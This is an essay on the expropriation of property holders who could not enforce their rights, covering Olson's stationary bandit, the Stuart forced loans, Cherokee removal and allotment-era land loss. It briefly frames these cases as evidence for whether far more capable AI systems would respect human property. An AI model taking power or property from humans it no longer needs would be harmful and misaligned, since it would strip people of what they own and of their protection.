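# Expropriation of Property Holders Who Lacked the Power to Enforce Their Rights

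## What makes a property right hold

Expropriation is the taking of property from its holder without the holder's free consent. The taker may use an army, a statute, a tax or a forced sale, and may pay something or nothing. A king who empties a merchant's strongroom to pay his soldiers expropriates the merchant, and so does a city that compels a family to sell a house in the path of a road, even at the market price. In many historical expropriations, the victims held a treaty, a registered deed or sometimes a court judgment in their favour. These documents did not protect them, although similar ones are enough for most owners most of the time.

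The word "ownership" can refer to several different things. Title is the legally recognised claim to own something. Enforcement is the courts, officials and force that make other people respect that claim. Bargaining power is the holder's ability to respond when others ignore the claim, by withholding something they want, harming them or getting an ally to act.

Suppose a widow owns a farm, and her title is recorded in a land register. If a neighbour moves his fence ten metres onto her field, she can sue him, a judge can rule for her, and a sheriff can make him move it back. But if the sheriff is the neighbour's brother, or the government itself wants the field, nobody will enforce her title, even though the entry in the register hasn't changed. She then has only her bargaining power, which might come from the taxes she pays, the grain she could stop selling, sons with rifles, or a cousin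 in parliament. Most owners in settled countries never learn how much bargaining power they have, because officials enforce their rights for them.

The economist Mancur Olson made the same distinction between having a thing and owning it. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he wrote that where bandits roam freely, people may have possessions, but nobody has a claim that society will enforce. Private property therefore needs a government, and owners then need protection from the government too, since it is the strongest party around. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), a study of seventeenth-century England, North and Weingast ask what stops a state from taking everything when it is better at violence than anyone it governs.

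### Why a stronger party holds back

Force costs money even when the stronger side is sure to win, because someone has to pay the soldiers and the clerks who find the property, list it and keep the old owner off it. Some rulers lack the means altogether. North and Weingast judge that the revolt against Charles I in the 1640s would probably have failed if he had kept a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did.

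Owners also supply things such as taxes, rent, loans, goods and labour until they are ruined. Whoever expropriates them must give these up or find them elsewhere.

Other owners' reactions can also protect a property right. When one group loses its property, others may fear being next and hide their money, move it abroad or refuse to lend. In 1617 James I of England raised nearly £100,000 in London at 10 percent for one year. When the year ended, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They were not repaid until 1628. By the 1630s, according to North and Weingast, the Crown could borrow neither in London nor abroad, and in 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety. This treatment of lenders helps explain why London's moneyed men took Parliament's side in the civil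 war that followed.

Owners who are too weak to enforce their rights may have allies who can. A foreign government can threaten war or a boycott on the owner's behalf, and a trade association can do something similar. Greif and colleagues argued in 1994 that medieval merchant guilds arose for this purpose, so that a ruler who robbed one member faced a threat from all of them. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in a survey of institutions and economic growth, doubt that the guilds did much of this in practice. Any security the guilds won went only to their own members, and they also attacked the trade of rival merchants.

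The last thing that can make a property right hold is commitment, moral or legal. A ruler may think theft is wrong, or judges and legislators may be able to stop him. North and Weingast doubt that good behaviour alone is enough, because rulers have very seldom kept to it once they ran short of money, as they eventually do.

### The stationary bandit

Olson's theory of the stationary bandit concerns the taxes that a living owner pays. Olson thought of it while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords conquered territories with armed bands, taxed the inhabitants heavily and kept much of the proceeds. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress bandits and defeated the large force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Apparently most people under Feng much preferred him to the roving bandits, although he stole from them continuously and the roving bandits came and went.

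Olson thought people were rational to prefer a settled bandit to a roving one. A roving bandit has no stake in what happens after he leaves, so he takes all he can, and people who expect him stop producing anything worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out does better by taking a regular share, which Olson calls tax theft. His victims go on working because they keep the rest, and some of them save and invest, so there is more to tax next year. He raises the tax rate only to the point where a further rise would shrink production so much that he collected less. He also gains from providing peace and other public services whenever they raise taxable income enough, and Olson compares him with a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

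The arrangement depends on how far ahead the bandit looks. Suppose a mill worth 100 yields him 10 a year in tax. Over thirty years he collects 300 by leaving it with the miller. If he expects to lose power in three years, he collects 30 by taxing it and 100 by seizing and selling it. Olson's general rule is that a ruler gains by confiscating any asset whose tax yield, over the time he cares about, is less than its value. This is why Olson thinks subjects had good reason to be sincere when they shouted "long live the king".

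The theory of the settled bandit offers weak owners only limited reassurance. The bandit wants the land to stay productive, but he may not want it to stay with its present holder if somebody else would work it and pay more tax.

### Why rulers struggle to bind themselves

A ruler who expects to stay in power for a long time wants owners to trust him, because people who trust him invest and lend. He can promise never to confiscate. But Olson points out that, by definition, no judge can overrule an absolute ruler, so nobody can hold him to the promise.

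North and Weingast consider a king who borrows money and agrees to repay it with interest on a certain date. The usual explanation for why he would keep the agreement is reputation, since he will want to borrow again. That is often enough, but it fails when the king finds another lender. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate there on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a wealthy military order, in similar circumstances. Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, found such seizures common and built a model that explains their timing without assuming that either side was irrational.

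Reputation also fails to restrain a king when a war threatens his survival. If he may not be on the throne next year, he values money he can seize now far more than the ability to borrow later.

North and Weingast argue that property became more secure in England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when James II's opponents removed him and Parliament gave the crown to William and Mary. From then on the king needed Parliament's assent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament represented wealthy people, so they could now veto seizures of their own property. Parliament had brought down two kings in fifty years, which made the threat of removal believable. In return, it voted the new king enough tax revenue to remove his predecessors' main reason for seizing property. Both sides gained by keeping the bargain, and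 North and Weingast think no constitution lasts without this.

North and Weingast take their evidence from the market for government debt. The debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, roughly 40 percent of national output. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s. They infer from the increased lending and lower rates that lenders had come to regard the government as a much safer debtor.

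Sussman and Yafeh (2006) raise a serious objection to the evidence from interest rates. In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, they found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. The rates also moved together with Dutch ones, and Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. If lenders had believed the settlement was binding, they should have lowered Britain's rates sooner, and below those of governments that had promised less. This weakens the claim that new institutions quickly earn lenders' trust. It weakens the reasoning about loans much less, since that reasoning explains the Stuarts' forced loans whether or not Parliament solved the problem in 1688.

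Ogilvie and Carus note that Parliament upheld slave ownership and the slave trade throughout the eighteenth century. They cite Adam Smith, who believed that a slave was better off under an arbitrary government than under a free one, because in a free country the master might sit in the assembly or vote for its members, and a magistrate would be afraid to interfere with him. A government can thus give some groups secure property and others none, which is called selective enforcement. Owners outside the favoured group therefore have little assurance that their property is safe, even if property around them generally is.

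### The taking condition

Most of these restraints fit into one line of arithmetic. Taking pays when

**G > F + T + S**

G is the taker's gain from the property, minus any compensation. F is the cost of force, including the cost of facing the holder's allies and getting around the courts. T is the lost trade with the victim, counting taxes, loans and labour as trade. S is the damage done by other owners' fear that they will be next. This taking condition is a simplification made for this reference. It borrows from Olson and from North and Weingast, but neither work contains it.

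Suppose, to use invented figures, that a taker would gain 100 by seizing a property. Force would cost him 20, losing the victim's trade would cost 30, and the reaction of frightened owners elsewhere would cost 60. The costs total 110, so a taker who compares them with the gain leaves the property alone. If the victim's trade then becomes worthless to him, perhaps because he has found another supplier, the costs fall to 80 and he would gain 20 by seizing the property, even though neither the property nor the title has changed. Other changes can also affect whether seizure is profitable.

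| Situation | G | F | T | S | Total cost | Does taking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The holder trades and other owners worry | 100 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 110 | No |
| The holder's trade is worth nothing | 100 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 80 | Yes |
| Trade is worth nothing, but an ally makes force dearer | 100 | 45 | 0 | 60 | 105 | No |
| Other owners feel sure they are not next | 100 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 | Yes |
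| The taker counts future losses at half their value | 100 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 65 | Yes |

Edward I's treatment of the Jews, as North and Weingast explain it, resembles the second row. The last row describes a king at war, or Olson's ruler with three years left. He discounts the lost trade and the damage from fear because they come later, but he has to pay for force now. When a holder has no trade to offer and no ally, G minus F is 80, so the damage from other owners' fear must exceed 80 to keep the property safe. The holder's safety then depends entirely on how those owners interpret the seizure. If they decide that it could never happen to people like them, they won't be afraid, and the holder has no protection left.

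Weighing the taker's gains against its losses treats the taker as one person, but the taker is usually a group. Land buyers may keep the gain while taxpayers pay for the soldiers and merchants suffer from the loss of confidence. Olson says a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity, so it bears less than a hundredth of any harm to the country as a whole. It has no reason to stop until that harm is at least a hundred times its gain. A seizure can therefore go ahead even when the state loses more than it gains, because the people pushing for it bear little of the loss.

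Takers may also want something other than wealth. *Are stationary bandits better?*, a 2006 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues against Olson that rulers such as Stalin and Mao may have been maximising their personal power, or something odder. Such a ruler may prefer his subjects poor, since a richer and freer society might overthrow him. Olson concedes that rational self-interest is "much too simple to do justice to reality". The formula also leaves out hatred and conscience, though a government that hates a group may ruin it at a loss to itself, and one with a conscience may leave a defenceless group alone even when robbing it would be profitable.

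A subtler danger is that the condition can be made to explain any outcome, because one can always say afterwards that the costs must have been low if property was seized and high if it was not. The explanation is useful only if there is separate evidence of what the army cost, what the victims produced, and whether other owners were in fact frightened.

The historical cases test whether law, other owners, outside allies or conscience protected holders' property, or at least got them paid, once they no longer had anything the takers needed or feared. The answer bears on the current debate over whether far more capable AI systems would respect what humans own.

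## Cherokee removal, 1785–1838

In the 1780s the Cherokee lived in the southern Appalachians and nearby valleys, in parts of what are now Georgia, Tennessee, Alabama and the Carolinas. Over the next fifty years they obtained treaties that guaranteed their land and won the backing of the United States Supreme Court. They also had supporters in Congress and the churches. In 1838 American soldiers forced most of those who remained to move west of the Mississippi.

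### The treaties

For most of the eighteenth century Britain, France and Spain were rivals in North America, and all three wanted Native nations as allies. Chief Justice John Marshall, in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), attributed those nations' security to this rivalry. He wrote that they might be "formidable enemies, or effective friends", so European governments courted them with presents and flattery instead of provoking them with claims to their land. During the War of Independence Congress also courted Native nations, because it feared they would fight for Britain.

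The Cherokee fought for Britain in the Revolutionary War, which nearly destroyed them. The ethnographer James Mooney describes burned towns, wasted fields and starving families, followed by smallpox in 1783. When commissioners from Congress met them at Hopewell, South Carolina, in November 1785, the Cherokee were weaker than when Europeans had sought their alliance. Marshall thought this explained the "higher tone" of the treaty, in which the United States claimed to "give" the Cherokee peace. He added that the Americans had wanted peace at least as much, since their commissioners had travelled to the Cherokee to get it.

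The Hopewell agreement, *Treaty with the Cherokee* (1785), fixed a boundary for Cherokee land and allowed the Cherokee to send a deputy to Congress. Any citizen who settled on the Cherokee side and did not leave within six months lost the protection of the United States, and the Cherokee could punish him or not as they pleased. But the treaty exempted settlers already living between the French Broad and Holston rivers and left their case for Congress to decide.

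Nobody enforced the line. According to *The Cherokee Cases* (Berutti, 1992), North Carolina refused to recognise the treaty, and President Washington did not press the point because he needed the state to ratify the Constitution. By the time it did, too many settlers had moved in. The next agreement, *A Treaty of Peace and Friendship* (1791), usually called the Treaty of Holston, took from the Cherokee land that, according to Mooney, white settlers already fully occupied. The United States promised $1,000 a year for it, soon raised to $1,500, and in Article 7 "solemnly" guaranteed all the land the Cherokee had not given up. Seven years later, after complaints from Tennessee, a third treaty moved the line again for $25,000.

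In return for the guarantee, the Cherokee accepted the protection of the United States and "of no other sovereign whosoever". They promised not to make treaties with any foreign power, individual state or private citizen, and they let the United States alone regulate their trade. These terms probably did them little harm at the time, because the federal government was the most likely to restrain the settlers, but they left the Cherokee with nobody else to turn to if it became unwilling to protect them.

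Eleven years after the Treaty of Holston, the United States made Georgia a promise that conflicted with the treaty. Georgia gave up its claims to the land that became Alabama and Mississippi, and in exchange the United States agreed to end Indian title inside Georgia as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. Levy's *Cherokee Indian Cases* notes that the United States had already promised the Cherokee to secure their land. Because the agreement with Georgia required peaceable means, the government could keep both promises if the Cherokee agreed to sell.

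In February 1803, about seventeen years after the Treaty of Hopewell, President Thomas Jefferson wrote to William Henry Harrison, the governor of the Indiana Territory, that white settlements would gradually surround the Indians, who would either become American citizens or move beyond the Mississippi. He wrote that American strength was now obvious to them, since "we have only to shut our hand to crush them", and that only humanity held the government back.

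### What the Cherokee were held to own

In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court decided what kind of title Native nations had. The plaintiffs claimed land that chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw had sold to private buyers in 1773 and 1775. Both sides accepted that these peoples had been in rightful possession and that the chiefs had authority to act for them. The Court nevertheless held that American courts could not recognise the purchases.

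In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh*, Marshall started from a rule that European governments had made to avoid fighting each other over the continent. The government that "discovered" a territory gained the sole right among Europeans to acquire it from the inhabitants. The United States had inherited that right from Britain. Native nations kept a right of occupancy, so they could legally stay on the land and use it as they chose, but could sell it only to the government. Marshall compared this right to a lease, under which a tenant possesses land that somebody else owns.

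Marshall did not claim that the rule was just. "Conquest gives a title which the courts of the conqueror cannot deny," he wrote. Nearly every land title in the original colonies came from a royal grant of land where Native people were living, so rejecting the rule would have cast doubt on the property of most white Americans.

The ruling left the Cherokee with one lawful buyer, the government they relied on for protection. They could not seek rival bids, and no private purchaser would gain an interest in defending their title. The ruling also put their ownership in a separate class from that of white farmers in Georgia, who held their land under government grants. A white farmer could watch the government extinguish an Indian title without thinking his own deed any less safe, so he would have little of the fear of being next that made London's merchants wary of the Stuarts.

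Marshall wrote that a conqueror generally leaves the conquered their property because public opinion demands it, and ignoring public opinion brings "injury to his fame, and hazard to his power". He thought this principle could not apply to Native Americans, whom he called fierce savages living mainly from the forest, because the victors could neither absorb them nor govern them as a separate people.

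### Georgia extends its laws

By the 1820s most Cherokee had given up hunting for farming. They had schools, churches and a newspaper, the *Cherokee Phoenix*, and they wrote their language in a script devised by Sequoyah, a Cherokee. The federal government had encouraged these changes. In the Treaty of Holston it had promised them farm tools so that they would become "herdsmen and cultivators", and in 1819 Congress provided money for teachers.

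Success at farming made the Cherokee less willing to sell, and they declared that they would part with no more land. In 1827 they adopted a constitution modelled on that of the United States. Georgia's leaders took this to mean that the promise of 1802 might never be kept. *Limits of Legal Action* (Norgren and Shattuck 1978) reports that the state accused the federal government of having "aided and abetted" the change. Meanwhile the land had become more valuable. Cotton exhausted the soil, so planters constantly wanted new fields, and in the late 1820s prospectors found gold in the Cherokee country.

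On 20 December 1828 the Georgia legislature passed a law that extended the state's authority over the Cherokee, annulled their constitution and laws, and took their land. Anyone who resisted emigration could go to prison. The law also stated that Indians who stayed would not be treated as equals. Georgia barred them from testifying against white people in its courts, so a Cherokee farmer whose white neighbour stole his cattle might have no legal way to prove it. The state later made it a crime for the Cherokee to hold a council, and it created an armed guard to protect the gold mines.

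Andrew Jackson, who had won the presidency a few weeks before the 1828 law, took Georgia's side. He withdrew the federal troops sent to protect the Cherokee, and his Secretary of War told the tribe in writing that the President would not interfere. His officials also held up the annual payments promised in the treaties. In December 1829 Jackson told Congress that the tribes would be destroyed if they stayed within the states, and that humanity and national honour required an effort to prevent this.

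The Indian Removal Act of 1830 let the President offer tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their land in the east, and pay for the houses and other improvements they left behind. It gave him no power to drive anyone out, and it stated that nothing in it authorised the breach of an existing treaty. Senators such as Daniel Webster and Theodore Frelinghuysen opposed it, arguing that the treaties were binding. The bill passed the House by only a handful of votes.

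Jackson wanted the same outcome as Jefferson and also described it as kindness. But Jefferson thought Native people might remain as citizens, and he relied on purchases and the slow pressure of settlement to obtain their land. Jackson left the Cherokee formally free to refuse his offer, but he withdrew federal protection and let Georgia make refusal unbearable. He also inherited a problem that Jefferson had put off, since the compact with Georgia dated from Jefferson's presidency and the Cherokee had now stopped selling land.

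### Two cases in the Supreme Court

After the Removal Act the Cherokee could fight or go to court. They chose court and hired William Wirt, a former Attorney General, and John Sergeant, a prominent Philadelphia lawyer, both opponents of Jackson. Wirt had once favoured removal. Norgren and Shattuck argue that he and the other politicians backing the case cared more about embarrassing the President than about the Cherokee. Their motives were probably mixed, because Wirt had also come to think the Cherokee were legally in the right, and he kept litigating for years after an early defeat.

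The lawyers' first chance came when a Georgia court sentenced a Cherokee named Corn Tassel to death for a killing in Cherokee territory. The Supreme Court ordered Georgia to explain why the Court should not review the case. The legislature resolved to ignore the order, and the state hanged Tassel. Wirt and Sergeant then sued in the name of the Cherokee Nation. The Constitution allows a foreign state to sue an American state directly in the Supreme Court, so the suit depended on whether the Cherokee Nation was a foreign state.

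In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Marshall agreed that the Cherokees were a state, in the sense of a distinct political society capable of governing itself. But he held that the Court could not hear their case because they were not a foreign state. He reasoned that they lived within the borders of the United States and had accepted its protection, and that the Constitution lists "foreign nations" and "Indian tribes" separately when it gives Congress power over commerce. He called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States with that of a ward to a guardian.

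Marshall then raised another difficulty that he did not need to decide. The Cherokee were asking the Court to restrain Georgia's use of physical force, and he wrote that such an intervention "savors too much of the exercise of political power". Norgren and Shattuck take the remark as a sign that he was protecting the Court. A bill to end its power to review state courts was before the House at the time, and he had little reason to expect Jackson's support if Georgia defied him. Justices Smith Thompson and Joseph Story dissented and would have ordered Georgia to stop. Marshall left open the possibility of a future suit about the land, "in a proper case with proper parties".

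To get rid of white missionaries who were encouraging the Cherokee to resist, Georgia required every white person living in the Cherokee country to obtain a licence and swear an oath. Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, refused. A Georgia court released him after one arrest because it considered him a federal agent, but the Jackson administration then told the governor that he was not, and dismissed him as postmaster of New Echota, the Cherokee capital. He moved to another mission to avoid arrest. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, the state's guard seized him again when he came home to console his wife after their daughter died. In September 1831 he and another missionary, Elizur Butler, were sentenced to four years of hard labour.

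Worcester was an American citizen appealing against a criminal conviction, so the Court had jurisdiction, which it had lacked in the Cherokee's own suit. In March 1832 it overturned his conviction, with one justice dissenting. Marshall held that the Cherokee were a distinct community in whose territory "the laws of Georgia can have no force". The treaties had guaranteed their land and their right to govern themselves, and only the federal government could deal with them. They had not given up their independence by accepting its protection, he reasoned, since weak states often accept the protection of stronger ones without ceasing to be states.

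### Why the judgment changed nothing

The judgment was much narrower than the opinion. It reversed the missionaries' convictions and required Georgia to free them. The Cherokee were not parties to the case, and the Court did not order anyone to leave their land. Even if Georgia had obeyed at once, the Cherokee would still have needed federal officers or soldiers to keep Georgians out of their country.

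Georgia did not obey the ruling. The Supreme Court sent its mandate to the Georgia court that had tried the missionaries, but both the judge and the governor avoided putting their refusal in writing. Norgren and Shattuck explain that without a written record the Supreme Court could take no further step. The Court had in any case adjourned on 17 March, two weeks after the decision, and would not sit again until the following January.

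The Court also did not prepare an order for federal marshals to carry out the judgment. Berutti infers that the justices expected Jackson to ignore such an order and did not want to give him the opportunity. Without an order, Jackson never formally disobeyed the Court. But he did not need one to protect the Cherokee, because the treaties already obliged the United States to do so, and he had chosen not to when he withdrew the troops.

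Most historians now think that Jackson probably never gave his famous response, "John Marshall has made his decision; now let him enforce it," though Norgren and Shattuck repeat the substance of it as fact. The remark first appeared in print in 1864, when the newspaper editor Horace Greeley attributed the story to a former congressman from Massachusetts. But Jackson did write to his friend John Coffee in April 1832 that the decision "has fell still born" and that the Court could not force Georgia to yield.

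For a few weeks at the end of 1832, it looked as though President Jackson might have to change his position on Georgia. In November, South Carolina declared a federal tariff void within the state, a step known as nullification. Jackson treated this as rebellion and asked Congress for powers to enforce federal law. Georgia was nullifying federal treaties in much the same way, and the missionaries were preparing to return to the Supreme Court in January. Jackson would have struggled to explain why he threatened force against South Carolina but allowed Georgia to ignore the Court.

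The threat of disunion worked against the Cherokee. Georgia had not joined South Carolina, and Jackson wanted to keep it from doing so. Many of the politicians who had supported the Cherokee to oppose him now backed him as the defender of the Union. The governor's representatives told Worcester and Butler that their refusal to accept a pardon might cause a civil war. The mission board in Boston advised them to drop the case, and Norgren and Shattuck suspect that a generous federal offer of aid to the board influenced its decision. Levy's *Cherokee Indian Cases* adds that the Cherokee's lawyers persuaded them to stop litigating to avoid breaking up the coalition against South Carolina.

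The missionaries withdrew their suit in January 1833 and accepted pardons from Georgia's governor, Wilson Lumpkin. Congress soon passed Jackson's force bill, which gave the federal courts stronger means of dealing with a defiant state, but no case about the Cherokee remained in which the courts could use them.

### The lottery, the treaty and the march

While Worcester was in prison, Georgia began giving away the Cherokee country. Surveyors divided it into lots, which the state distributed to white citizens by public lottery. Winners paid a small fee. A family in Savannah could win a mountain farm that a Cherokee family had built and was still working. The lottery gave voters who won land a personal interest in removal.

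Most Cherokee supported their elected principal chief, John Ross, who wanted to hold out against removal. A minority led by Major Ridge, his son John Ridge and the newspaper editor Elias Boudinot concluded that the nation would lose its land anyway and should sell while it could still get something for it. John Ridge and Boudinot had earlier put great faith in the Court and in their friends in Washington. Norgren and Shattuck say that federal agents used bribery and deceit to widen the split.

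In December 1835 members of the minority signed a treaty at New Echota. It gave up all Cherokee land in the east for $5 million and new land in the west, and the United States agreed to pay for the move. Berutti is wrong that no member of the Cherokee Nation signed it, but no one signed on behalf of its elected government. Ross sent Congress a petition against the treaty, with the names of thousands of Cherokee, including children. The Senate ratified the treaty in 1836 by barely more than the required two-thirds majority.

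Most of the Cherokee had not left when the treaty's two-year deadline ran out in 1838. Federal troops and state militia then took families from their homes and held them in camps, and that summer and the following winter the Cherokee travelled to what is now Oklahoma. Norgren and Shattuck write that a third of the nation died. Many accounts give a lower figure. Estimates differ because nobody kept a full count, and because some cover only the journey while others add deaths in the camps and in the first months in the west. The highest estimates also include the children who would otherwise have been born.

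Under the treaty, government agents were to value each household's buildings, fields and ferries and pay for them after deducting the owner's debts. Whatever remained of the $5 million after various charges and investments was to be divided equally among the Cherokee. The total was not a market price, because the only lawful buyer set it after Georgia had already distributed much of the land. The government and the Cherokee then argued for years over whether the cost of the journey should come out of the money. The government also promised that the land in the west would belong to the Cherokee permanently, but Congress broke that promise too, through Allotment later in the century.

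### Who gained

Georgia and the Union stood to gain and lose quite different things.

| | Georgia | The Union |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Cotton land, gold, taxable farms and authority over its whole territory | Georgia's loyalty during the nullification crisis, southern votes for Jackson, and some land in Alabama to sell |
| Cost of force | Its guard and militia | The army in 1838, and other wars of removal |
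| Price paid to the holders | Nothing | $5 million, land in the west and the cost of the move |
| Lost trade | Little, since new settlers would farm the same land | Little, and no further need of the Cherokee as allies |
| Other owners' fear | Hardly any among white landowners | Little among white landowners, though some justices feared for the Court's authority |

Georgia plainly met the taking condition, because its citizens received the land and the federal Treasury paid for nearly everything. The interest in future taxes that restrains Olson's settled ruler did not protect the Cherokee, however well they farmed. Georgia expected its own citizens, who unlike the Cherokee could vote, to farm the land at least as profitably.

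It is harder to say whether the Union came out ahead, even financially. Cherokee removal was part of a larger policy that also opened Creek, Choctaw and Chickasaw land to cotton planters and gave the Treasury a great deal of land to sell in Alabama and Mississippi. The same policy led to the Second Seminole War (1835–1842), in which the Seminole fought removal from Florida. That war alone cost the federal government several times what it had promised the Cherokee, and gained it much less valuable land. If the Union lost on the whole, some would call removal irrational and so a weak guide to what AI systems would do. But the southern planters, settlers and politicians who pressed hardest for it did not bear most of the cost.

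Norgren and Shattuck suggest that armed resistance might have been the Cherokee's only real alternative. The Seminole did fight, which made their removal extremely expensive, and a few hundred of them were still in Florida when the army gave up. But by then the government had shipped most of them west, and many had died in the fighting.

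## Allotment, guardianship and Osage oil money

The government had used soldiers to remove tribes from their land. Between 1887 and 1934, tribes lost land mostly through surveys, county tax sales and private sales, under laws whose sponsors often described them as protection for the owners.

Until 1871 the United States dealt with tribes by treaty. The Senate approved treaties by a two-thirds vote, and the House of Representatives, which had to help fund them, resented having no say. In March 1871 Congress ended treaty-making with tribes but left existing treaties in force. Federal commissioners kept negotiating agreements, but these became law by simple majorities in both houses, and Congress could change the terms before passing them.

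### How allotment worked

Allotment meant dividing a tribe's common land into plots for individual members and selling the rest or opening it to others. The General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act, made it national policy. Reformers supported it because they believed that private farms would turn Native people into self-supporting citizens, while settlers, speculators and western politicians wanted the land. A minority of the House Committee on Indian Affairs objected that the real aim was to move land "out of Indian hands and into the hands of white settlers" (quoted in *Fatal trade-off*, Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research).

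Under the act (National Archives, *Dawes Act (1887)*), the President chose reservations he thought good for farming or grazing and had them surveyed. Each head of a family received 160 acres, each single adult or orphan 80, and each other child 40. Members had four years to pick their plots, after which a federal agent could pick for them. *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy* (Miller, Shane and Snipp, 2024) reports that agents assigned the land in about 80 percent of cases.

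The government held each plot in trust for twenty-five years, and any sale or contract the owner made for the land in that time was void. The owner then received a fee patent, a deed giving full ownership. Meanwhile, the government could buy the "surplus" land left after the division and pass it to settlers. The act required the tribe's consent to this sale, but the Treasury kept the purchase money at 3 percent interest, and Congress decided how to spend it on the tribe's "education and civilization".

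A hypothetical tribe of 200 families, each with two parents and three children, owns 500,000 acres. Each family receives 160 acres for its head and 120 for the children, so the allotments total 56,000 acres. The other 444,000 acres become surplus.

Owners could also lose their plots once the trust ended, because a fee patent let them sell or mortgage the land and let the county tax it. A family with little cash income could lose its farm over a few years of unpaid tax, or sell it first. The *History of Public Land Law Development* concludes that the act's supporters expected owners to sell as soon as they could. Like New Zealand's land court, which broke up Māori collective ownership, allotment let buyers approach individual owners, some of them in debt, instead of a tribe that could refuse.

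In 1906 the Burke Act allowed the Secretary of the Interior to end the trust early for any owner he judged "competent". From 1917 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, Cato Sells, issued patents in large numbers to people of less than half Indian ancestry, many of whom had not asked for them. Either judgment could harm the owner. Those judged competent lost the trust's protection against taxes and creditors, while those judged incompetent kept the land but could not sell, lease or borrow against it without permission.

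The Dawes Act at first exempted the Cherokee, the Creek, the Osage and several other peoples. In 1893 President Cleveland appointed a commission, led by Dawes, to press the Cherokee and their neighbours to accept allotment, and the Curtis Act of 1898 left them little choice.

Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. Of the roughly 90 million acres lost, tribes ceded or the government sold as surplus 60 million, according to Rutgers University. Individual owners presumably lost most of the other 30 million through sales and tax forfeitures. Miller and colleagues give a slightly smaller total loss of 86 million acres.

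### Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock

In the Treaty of Medicine Lodge (1867), the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache accepted a reservation in what is now Oklahoma. Article 12 provided that no later treaty giving up the common land would be valid unless at least three-quarters of the adult men signed it. In October 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to allot the reservation and sell the surplus land. The government's agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, so 456 signatures were enough.

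The tribes soon protested that interpreters had misled them. They later alleged that the interpreters had promised $2.50 an acre. The agreement offered $2 million for roughly 2,150,000 usable acres, or 93 cents an acre. The tribes also disputed the count. When the Senate asked about it in 1899, the Secretary of the Interior reported from a payment roll that the tribes had 725 men over eighteen, of whom 639 were at least twenty-one. The signatures fell 87 short of three-quarters of the larger number and 23 short of three-quarters of the smaller.

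The bill to carry out the agreement failed in the Senate. In 1900 a House committee attached the agreement to a bill about the Fort Hall reservation in Idaho. Congress passed that bill under a title that still mentioned only Idaho, though it added 480,000 acres of common grazing land for the three tribes. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued in June 1901. President McKinley opened the surplus land to settlers that August, while his appeal was pending.

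In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), Justice Edward White of the U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider the allegations of fraud or the missing signatures. He reasoned that the tribes were wards of the government, and that if Article 12 bound Congress, Congress could not act for them in an emergency without their consent. He held that Congress could override a treaty with a tribe by passing a later statute, as it could with a foreign treaty, and that courts had to presume Congress acted in good faith. He described the sale as "a mere change in the form of investment", since the tribes would own money instead of land. If the sale had injured them, he said, they could ask Congress for relief.

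The Cherokee had won *Worcester v. Georgia* by relying on treaties against a state. White noted that none of these precedents concerned Congress. His comparison with foreign treaties is correct in that American courts let statutes override them. But a foreign government can answer a broken treaty with tariffs, reprisals or war, and by 1903 the Kiowa could do none of these.

A victory in 1903 probably would not have restored the reservation. Settlers had been there for more than a year, and according to the Secretary of the Interior all but twelve members of the tribes had accepted allotments, though Lone Wolf swore that he had not. The ruling mattered more to other tribes, because Congress could now sell their surplus land without the consent that the Dawes Act had required.

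### What allotment did to the owners

In 1912 Native Americans were, on paper, wealthy per head compared with other groups, according to *American Indian Wealth in the Early Twentieth Century* (Feir, Jones and Redish, 2024). The paper bases its estimates on reports by the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency that managed reservations. Wealth per head ranged between districts from $90 to more than $600,000 in 2019 dollars, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The decline in Native American wealth* (2024). By 1927 the average had fallen by nearly half. The estimates depend on the Bureau's valuations, and much of this wealth was land and money that its owners could not freely use.

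Miller and colleagues studied whether allotment affected mortality. The 1910 census asked Native respondents what year they had received an allotment, and asked married women how many children they had borne and how many were still living. The researchers compared women of the same tribe who had received allotments at different ages, adjusting for their current age. A woman who received her plot at fifteen had spent more of her childbearing years under the policy than one who received it at forty. In the version published in 2025, they estimate that allotment raised the share of children who died by a little more than 15 percent. They also compared the sizes of birth cohorts in the 1900 and 1910 censuses, for tribes allotted in that decade and tribes not yet allotted, and inferred that mortality among young people rose by nearly a third. The second estimate requires stronger assumptions,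 including that census-takers counted Native people the same way both times.

Keeping plots in trust protected owners from losing their land but caused other problems. In *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020) studied plots that were still in trust when Congress ended allotment in 1934, most of which have stayed in trust. Using satellite data from 1974 to 2012, they compared these with fee-simple plots in the same two-mile by two-mile square, with similar soil and terrain. The share of land under cultivation was 4 percentage points lower on the trust plots, and the share with buildings or other development was 0.2 points lower. They estimate that fee-simple title would add between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre.

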